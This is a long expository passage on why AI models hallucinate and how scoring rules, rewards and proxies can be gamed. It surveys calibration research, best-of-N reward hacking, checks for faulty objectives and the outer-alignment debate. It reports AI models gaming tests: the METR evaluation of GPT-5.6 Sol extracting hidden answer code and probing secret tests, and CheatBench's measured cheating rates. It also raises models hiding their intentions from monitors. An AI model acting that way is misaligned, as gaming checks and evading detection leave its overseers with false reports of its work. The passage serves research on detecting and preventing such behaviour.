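Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Such models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters harder to count. A related model that reasons in writing spelled the word out and found one D. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that rarity does not easily explain why models have often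 made up books and articles, since publications tend to appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

One criticism concerns what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth apart from the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper allows any set of statements to count as errors. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a false statement is a hallucination under either definition. The paper still assumes that someone can sort statements into valid ones and errors, which is harder to do for biographies than for birthdays.

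Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, contrary to a common claim. A program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poorly calibrated predictor of ordinary text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Later training could in principle move a language model towards this behaviour, and the argument about grading is meant to explain why developers have not fully achieved this.

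### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. The tests covered science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may score higher than an admission of ignorance on this test too.

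The survey covers only the most visible tests. One of the leaderboards draws from HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which treat "I don't know" as the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports a calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model answers as many questions as possible correctly while giving few wrong answers, and the test also records questions that a model doesn't attempt. Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote only the accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the first paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA.

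| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model. Per hundred questions, it answers 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points per error, would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, while a program that always says "I don't know" would score 0.

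Some newer evaluations do count errors. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for t = 0.5. Other tests publish the error rate next to the accuracy. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The site adds that the model was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it went beyond its training data. Buyers can take a published error rate into account, but it doesn't lower a model's place in a ranking by accuracy.

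The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the paper's central idea isn't new. In its post, OpenAI agrees that penalising wrong answers is an old idea but says its own contribution is different. It argues that the established tests must change, because adding a few tests that penalise errors will have little effect while hundreds of established ones reward guessing.

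### Telling models the price of an error

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried telling four leading models of 2025 how their answers to the SimpleQA questions would be marked. They first asked each question without mentioning marks, then added a sentence saying either how much credit "I don't know" would earn, or that only a correct answer would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

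The published average scores, with and without a penalty, let readers work out how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained. Rounding could throw these shares off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
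| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

Telling the first three models to guess hardly changed their accuracy, because they were already answering nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions and got considerably more right when told to guess, so its ordinary accuracy had understated what it could answer. The same happened with the two small models, where gpt-5-thinking-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when both were told the marking scheme.

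The models also responded to a stated penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even though they were told the scoring scheme. At a penalty of 3, a negative total means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Telling the models the scheme was therefore not enough to stop them from answering too often.

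Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to see which marking schemes would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They had each model answer a question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to about 14% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated the marking scheme, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

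Without a penalty, the model was told to guess, so abstaining made no sense and the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. GPT-5's small improvement there, from 50% to 51%, therefore came from a different procedure. The gains with penalties are a fairer test of the original method, and they were often much larger.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated thresholds are artificial, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be. The harm an error does also depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A test that states no threshold could check whether a model judges such differences sensibly, though its designers would have to decide how bad each error was. Marking every response as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves out useful partial answers, such as "sometime in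 autumn" for a birthday.

### Why models in use guess

The proof about right-or-wrong marking applies to a test-taker that knows the marking scheme and tries to maximise its score. It does not establish that a chatbot makes up a birthday because a leaderboard would reward it. OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed connection is that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their test scores. This selection happens outside the model, as in the population-based training that favoured manipulative learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It can favour guessing even if no model is ever given its marks.

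Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens throughout development, but they don't measure it. Their four-model experiment partly fits the explanation, since three of the models behaved by default much as they did when told to guess. But Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often, even though their developers faced the same leaderboards. The pressure evidently doesn't fully determine how a model behaves, and a developer can accept a lower accuracy score. The 2025 paper also lists other possible causes that researchers have proposed, including randomness in how models choose words and early mistakes that lead to further ones.

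Marks shape behaviour more directly in reinforcement learning, where developers often reward a model for each correct answer. The marking scheme is then part of training, so researchers can change it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward for models that reason in writing before they answer. Their model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

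c − (q − c)²,

which is the ordinary mark minus Brier's squared error for the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the thresholds above. Suppose a marker picks t at random between 0 and 1, marks the answer if q exceeds t, and otherwise gives the credit t for abstaining. The average mark is cq + (1 − q²)/2, which is half of that reward, plus one half, so the same behaviour is best under both.

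If an answer has probability p of being right, the model minimizes its expected squared error by stating a confidence of q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, an honest answer at 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would score a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage such deliberate mistakes. The logarithmic score has the same problem even when the mark for correctness is added, because its penalties are unlimited. An honest answer then scores lower on average than a deliberate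 mistake whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Guessing is still the best response under the new reward. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and can earn at most 0, while any guess with an honest confidence of p earns p² on average. But the guess now comes with a stated confidence, which helps the user judge how far to trust it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack information. They trained one version with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and another with the new reward, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other tests of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The calibration errors below are expected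 calibration errors, which are calculated by grouping answers of similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
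| New reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The right-or-wrong version got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because that version was not trained to state its confidence and gave a number only when the testers added a sentence asking for one. The version with a second model is a fairer comparison. Its results on HotpotQA were close to those of the new reward, but it requires training and running two models.

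A predictor can also get a low calibration error by reporting its average success rate every time, as the forecasters' records showed. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always claimed 62.1% would have no calibration error and a squared error of 0.235. Training with the new reward gave a squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the improvement therefore comes from no longer claiming near-certainty, and a smaller part comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time.

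Most of the overconfidence was present before the model was trained with the right-or-wrong reward. On the six unfamiliar tests, the calibration error was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, and the reward raised it to 0.46. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' claim that pretrained models are calibrated. Their claim concerns the probabilities a model gives to possible texts, and a model can have accurate probabilities of this kind and still write down a poor estimate of its confidence. They reproduce results showing that the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were accurate and became less so after reinforcement learning.

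Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. The two rewards led to almost equal accuracy on mathematics, 72.9% and 72.7%, but the new one lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar tests, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.9%. In another version, the model was first trained on written examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty. Calibration error on unfamiliar tests was even lower, at 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, perhaps because the extra training made the model lose other skills.

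In further tests by Damani and colleagues, the reward contributed much more to the improvement than asking the model to write about its doubts did. When they told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the new reward to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

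Accurate confidence is useful when a model answers the same question several times. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. The confidence figures can also be checked for consistency, since the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should add up to no more than 1. For the model trained with the new reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tests, so the model was still giving too much confidence to answers that could not all be right.

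## How to tell whether the stated problem is at fault

An unwanted answer is seldom enough to identify its cause. If a language model invents a birthday, the marking scheme may have favoured guessing, training may have stopped too early, or the question may be unlike those in training. Six checks help designers tell a fault in the stated problem from a fault in training or generalisation. The first three need only arithmetic or a small program, so designers can do them before training. The other three need a working system.

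### 1. Score the intended behaviour

The designer defines the intended behaviour precisely enough to calculate its expected score, then looks for a permitted behaviour that scores better. Finding one is enough to show that the stated problem is at fault, even if another behaviour would score better still. For example, when pairs of samples are scored with the adjusted CRPS, honest independent draws have an expected penalty of 0.564, while the fixed pair −3 and +3 has an expected penalty of 0.0008. That problem is therefore at fault regardless of how any particular predictor behaves.

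The comparison is fair only if both behaviours use the same information, since a predictor with more information can score better honestly. On artificial data, where the designer knows the true distribution, a strictly proper score also sets a limit that no honest forecaster can beat on average. Roberts's three-member ensemble went below that limit, with a penalty of 0.446 compared with 0.564 for the ideal forecaster. The true distribution of real weather is unknown, so this version of the check works only in simulations.

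Failing to find a higher-scoring behaviour proves much less than finding one, because the designer may have missed it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, did not expect a boat to win points by going in circles.

Once a system exists, its score gives a first indication of where the fault lies.

| System's score compared with the intended behaviour's | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Better on cases like those in training | Stated problem |
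| Worse on cases like those in training | Training, and possibly the stated problem too |
| Equal in training, worse on new cases | Generalisation |
| Equal everywhere, but the behaviour is unwanted | Stated problem, which does not separate the two behaviours |

If a predictor always answers −0.2 and +0.2, more training would widen the pair and move the predictor further from honest samples. The second row is easy to misread because this predictor's expected adjusted penalty, 0.614, is worse than that of honest sampling, which makes the predictor look undertrained.

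### 2. Solve a small version exactly

If the problem is small enough, a computer can find a best-scoring policy by trying every fixed policy, including those the designer might not have thought of. Trying only fixed policies is enough when nothing restricts the predictor's answers, because a randomised policy's expected score is then an average of the scores of fixed policies and can't exceed the best of them.

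Suppose a forecaster is scored by expected calibration error (ECE) over two days. The first day has a 50% chance of rain and the second is certain to be dry. She knows this, may forecast only 0%, 50% or 100%, and sees the first day's weather before making her second forecast. She has three choices for the first day, three for the second day if the first was wet, and three if it was dry, which makes 27 policies. The table gives the best second-day forecasts for each first-day forecast.

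| First forecast | Second forecast after rain | Second forecast after a dry day | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |

Under the honest policy, the forecaster says 50% and then 0% whatever happens, and the expected ECE is 0.25. The best of the 27 policies halves this by having her repeat 50% after a wet day, although she knows that the next day will be dry. The search found that she could offset an old error with a new one, without anyone having to guess this beforehand.

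The small version must keep the feature that causes the trouble. A version with only the first day loses it, because there is no earlier error to offset and every forecast has an expected ECE of 0.5. A small version can also exaggerate a fault. Roberts's recalibration greatly inflated the spread with three ensemble members but hardly at all with a hundred, so a designer who solved the three-member case would have found a real fault but badly overestimated its importance for a large ensemble.

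### 3. Draw what each answer can influence

When a problem is too large to solve, a designer can still draw a *causal influence diagram*, which shows which quantities affect which. It has one kind of node for decisions, another for chance events and a third for scores, and its arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows that quantity when choosing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives tests, with proofs, for identifying possible incentives from the arrows alone.

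The predictor that helped choose a town for outdoor concerts makes a good example. Suppose there are two concerts, and the second forecast will be honest whatever happens. The diagram for the first forecast then has these arrows:

- The first forecast and the first day's weather both lead to the first penalty.
- The first forecast leads to the choice of town for the second day.
- The town leads to the second day's weather, which leads to the second penalty.

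A predictor can have an incentive to control some quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to a score that counts. The town lies on such a chain. The predictor has no incentive to change the first day's weather, because no arrow leads to it from the forecast. If the designers score the first forecast on the first day alone, the second penalty no longer counts, so the chain through the town doesn't reach a score that counts and the incentive disappears.

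If there is no chain, this kind of incentive can't arise, whatever the probabilities and penalties. Finding a chain is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some probabilities and penalties would create the incentive. For example, if the second day's penalty counts only half as much as the first day's, honesty is the better choice, even though every arrow is still there.

Another test, from Everitt and colleagues, is whether a decision-maker could do better by knowing something. For a predictor that gives two samples and gets one joint penalty, an arrow runs from each sample to the penalty. The first sample therefore matters to the score even after the second is fixed, so a predictor that can see the first may gain by using it. If each sample had its own penalty, and both samples relied on the same information about the weather, the first sample would have no connection to the second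 penalty and seeing it would not help. The test does not show that hiding the first sample would be enough, because a predictor that knows each sample's place in the order can still answer −3 and then +3.

A diagram is reliable only if it includes all the relevant arrows, so it has to include the people and programs that select among models. A diagram of just one of Krueger and colleagues' learners, with immediate rewards, would have shown no path from a guess to the next step's penalty. Population-based training added such a path because it kept the learners that scored well on later steps.

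### 4. Use a measure that training left out

A score can't reveal behaviour that exploits it, because that behaviour scores well. The designer needs a second measure that is closer to the intention and wasn't used in training. For example, Roberts's recalibrated ensemble looked like an improvement by the adjusted CRPS, but the spread-error ratio revealed the problem.

Researchers can build the second measure into the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, on problems that use tables of data. The public part of each table contains a planted shortcut that the held-out part lacks, so an agent that relies on the shortcut does much better on the public part. Ordinary overfitting also produces a gap between the two results, so researchers need to compare its size with the gap on tables that have no shortcut. *BAITBENCH* also mentions ImpossibleBench,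 a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so an honest agent scores zero.

An evaluation by METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, shows how much results can differ when the same work is marked in two ways. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

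| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If METR caught every cheat, the model's horizon without cheating probably lies between the lowest and highest figures, because some of those attempts would have succeeded without cheating and others would have failed. Any missed cheats would make even the lowest figure too high. METR instead relied on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication,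 though METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

The gap between 11 and 270 hours shows that a model can pass METR's automatic tests without doing the tasks, but it does not explain why the model cheats. METR's tests gave it no reward, so the tendency must have come from its training. The training problems may have had similar loopholes, or the model may have behaved well in training and generalised badly. METR's results fit both explanations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

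Comparing several models on the same tasks can help distinguish a loophole in a task from a model's tendency to use it. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work, including mathematics, programming and visual tasks. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Grok cheated at a rate of 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%. Because every model faces the same opportunities, the differences must come largely from how their developers trained them. But a task is still faulty if one model leaves its loophole alone, since another model may exploit it. *CheatBench* also warns that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

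A second measure also loses its value once developers train against it. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train GPT-5.6 Sol to make its written reasoning look better, because such training would increase the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

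### 5. Change something that should not matter

If a behaviour is sound, irrelevant changes should not affect its quality. Roberts's ensemble transformer did better than the raw anomalies with nine members but worse with 100, although the weather was the same.

A simpler version of this check works for any predictor that gives two samples. The tester runs the predictor twice on the same question, takes the first sample from one run and the second from the other, and scores the mixed pair. Mixing doesn't change the expected penalty for independent samples. For mirrored samples of a standard normal outcome, it raises the expected penalty from 0.330 to 0.564, the same as for independent samples, because the two numbers no longer mirror each other.

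Mixing runs in this way misses the pair −3 and +3, because the first number is always −3 and the second is always +3. The tester can catch it by taking the first sample from both runs. The mixed pair is then −3 and −3, and the expected penalty rises from 0.0008 to 3.0. Each swap detects dependence only on what it changes, so passing one swap does not rule out other kinds of dependence.

A test can also suggest that the stated problem is at fault when it isn't. A larger ensemble gives a better estimate of the mean, so some improvement with size is legitimate. A network trained on nine members may also do badly with 100 only because it has never seen so many. Roberts could discount that explanation partly because his trajectory transformer, which corrects each member separately, performed about the same at both sizes. In tests of language models, the wording of the instructions usually matters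 too, and METR believes that both the prompts and the exact task instructions affect how often a model cheats.

### 6. Optimise harder

If the stated problem is sound, a stronger optimiser should improve both the score and the intended quality. A score that keeps rising while quality falls therefore suggests that the stated problem is at fault.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave reinforcement learning agents nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, and varied the agents' abilities through network size, length of training, precision of action and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the car join, but those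 with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left one driver stuck, and the average journey time, which the designers cared about, went up. Pan and colleagues found that such changes could be sudden as ability increased, so good behaviour in weaker agents is only limited evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

*Best-of-N* sampling is a cleaner experiment because nothing has to be retrained. A language model writes N answers to a question, and a second network, the *reward model*, estimates their quality and picks the one to return. Raising N strengthens the optimisation.

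Suppose 30% of the model's answers are right and get a reward of 1, while 69.9% are wrong and get 0. The remaining one in a thousand is wrong but happens to earn a reward of 2. A right answer is returned if the N candidates include at least one right answer and none of the flukes, which has probability

0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ.

| Candidates | Average reward of the chosen answer | Chosen answers that are right |
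|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 76% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 98% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 37% |

The reward rises at every step, but accuracy peaks at about 16 candidates and then falls because a large set is likely to contain a fluke. Yet the reward model is almost always correct, and its average squared error on the model's answers is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They compare best-of-N with some better way of answering and bound its shortfall in true reward. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

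RC/N + √(Nε²).

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. C measures *coverage*, or how rarely the language model produces the answers that the better method would give. In the example above, C is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, if the better method always gives a right answer. Adding candidates shrinks the first term, because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but enlarges the second term, because the search reaches rarer answers, on which the reward model can be badly wrong without much effect on its average error. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow in proportion to √(Nε²). The best N grows like (RC/ε)^(2/3), but designers may know neither C nor ε.

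Their experiments show the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of primary school mathematics problems. With a small reward model called OASST, accuracy first rose as candidates were added and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The next table gives the percentage change in accuracy when the language model Phi-3-Mini had 8,192 candidates instead of one. The MMLU results cover only its mathematics and chemistry questions, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

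| Test | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The outcome depends heavily on the reward model. The loss on GSM8K is well outside its margin of error of about 1.1, but the loss on MMLU only just exceeds its margin of 5.5. A gain at 8,192 candidates does not prove that accuracy was still rising, since accuracy could have been higher with fewer candidates.

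The language model is the same at every N, so neither its training nor its generalisation can explain the fall. The fault lies in the score used to choose its answers. That score comes from a reward model, a trained network that scored ordinary answers accurately but rare ones inaccurately. The reward model's failure to generalise therefore becomes a fault in the stated problem when its scores are used to select answers.

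Huang and colleagues propose a repair that limits how strongly the choice can favour a rare answer. Their method aims to return each answer with its original probability multiplied by

(r − λ)/β,

where r is its reward, β is a caution setting and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with rewards below λ are never returned. With β = 0.2 in the example, λ is about 0.34, and 99.2% of the returned answers are right however many candidates there are. Best-of-N would eventually return nothing but flukes. On GSM8K with OASST, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The repair prevented the damage but couldn't extract much help from a poor reward model.

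Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a numerical "true reward" may mean little for open-ended answers, because people usually judge these by comparing two of them. They instead measure quality by *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer is preferred to an ordinary one, with ties counting half. By this measure, best-of-N is as good as any method if N is well chosen, and the earlier repair can be much worse than a new variant they propose. Best-of-N still games the reward model when N is too large, so both analyses find the same fault, although the choice of quality measure affects which repair looks best.

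### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when the last check could never find a problem. By their definition, a proxy reward can be gamed if some change of behaviour raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Their theorem covers rewards that add up over a series of steps, and sets of policies that include every small variation on at least one policy, such as the set of all randomised policies. If neither reward is constant across such a set, the proxy can be gamed unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

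A proxy can rank individual answers in the same order as the designers do and still give a higher score to worse behaviour. Suppose a model can answer A, B or C. The designers value these answers at 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. A model that chooses between A and C with equal probability averages 1.5 on both scales. If it switches to always answering B, its proxy score rises to 2 but its true value falls to 1.

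The proof depends on both expected rewards being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward can be pictured as a sloping plane. Unless the two planes rise in exactly the same direction, a small change to a policy with room to vary can raise one reward while lowering the other.

The theorem doesn't apply if the designer sufficiently limits what the model may do. If the model may only give A every time, B every time or C every time, the proxy can't be gamed. Skalse and colleagues prove that informative proxies that can't be gamed always exist for finite sets of policies. The theorem also doesn't apply if the model must give two independent yes-or-no samples from the same distribution, because a single number then determines the whole policy and most small variations are forbidden. It doesn't cover ECE either, because ECE is not a sum over days.

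The condition may also be stricter than a designer needs. In the example, C is the best answer on both scales, so a model that reaches the best proxy score does what the designers want. Only a model that falls short of that score can do something they don't want. Outer alignment at optimum concerns only models that reach the best score.

### The dispute over outer alignment at optimum

Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be at least trying to do what we want. He calls a model optimal if it has the best possible loss on every input it ever encounters, including after training, so a table that only memorised the training answers would not count.

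Hubinger argued that some proposals for safe AI fail this condition because they rely on prediction. An idealised predictor such as Solomonoff induction gives some starting weight to every program. Some of these programs could simulate intelligent beings who predict well for a while to gain influence, then give answers that serve their own ends.

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that such a predictor is not optimal. Different starting weights lead to different predictions, and the best predictor is the one that does best on all the inputs it actually receives. A model that answers every scientific question correctly has no freedom to manipulate anyone, since changing an answer would make it wrong. The treacherous program does well in training but sacrifices accuracy later, so the fault is a failure to generalise. Finnveden made an exception for forecasts that change their own outcomes.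 In those cases, several different forecasts may each come true if made, and the predictor may achieve the lowest loss by making the world more predictable.

One critic objected that "prediction" is not a defined target until someone chooses both a score and a prior or other distribution over future cases. If they choose the Solomonoff prior, the target includes that prior's malign programs. If they choose the cases the model will actually meet, the best predictor would take account of how its answers affect later cases, as the concert predictor did. Finnveden preferred to define the optimum as predicting each word correctly when asked, which removes the incentive to influence later cases. He thought this matched what ordinary training rewards. Another critic agreed for plain gradient descent but noted that an outer process that tunes the training settings could restore the incentive, as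 population-based training did.

On this view, calling ideal prediction outer aligned doesn't reduce the difficulty, because designers still have to make the model generalise to inputs they can't check in advance. The classification is still useful for choosing a repair, since a different loss function won't help if the existing one already favours the right answers.

A further objection is that models with equal scores can behave differently. For any optimal model, we can imagine another that gives identical answers but first breaks into the computer it runs on. A loss that depends only on the answers gives both the same score, so no such loss would satisfy the definition. A loss that also penalised features of the model's internal working might satisfy it. Finnveden responded by leaving side effects out of the definition and counting only what the model does through its normal answers.

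His critic thought that this made "aligned" meaningless. If an image classifier can only attach labels, it might count as aligned even when its designers have accidentally swapped the labels for cats and dogs. Finnveden was willing to call such a classifier aligned but less useful. But if the test is whether the designers would accept the behaviour, the swapped labels are a fault in the stated problem. Scoring the intended behaviour would reveal the fault, because a classifier that called every cat a cat would be marked wrong each time.
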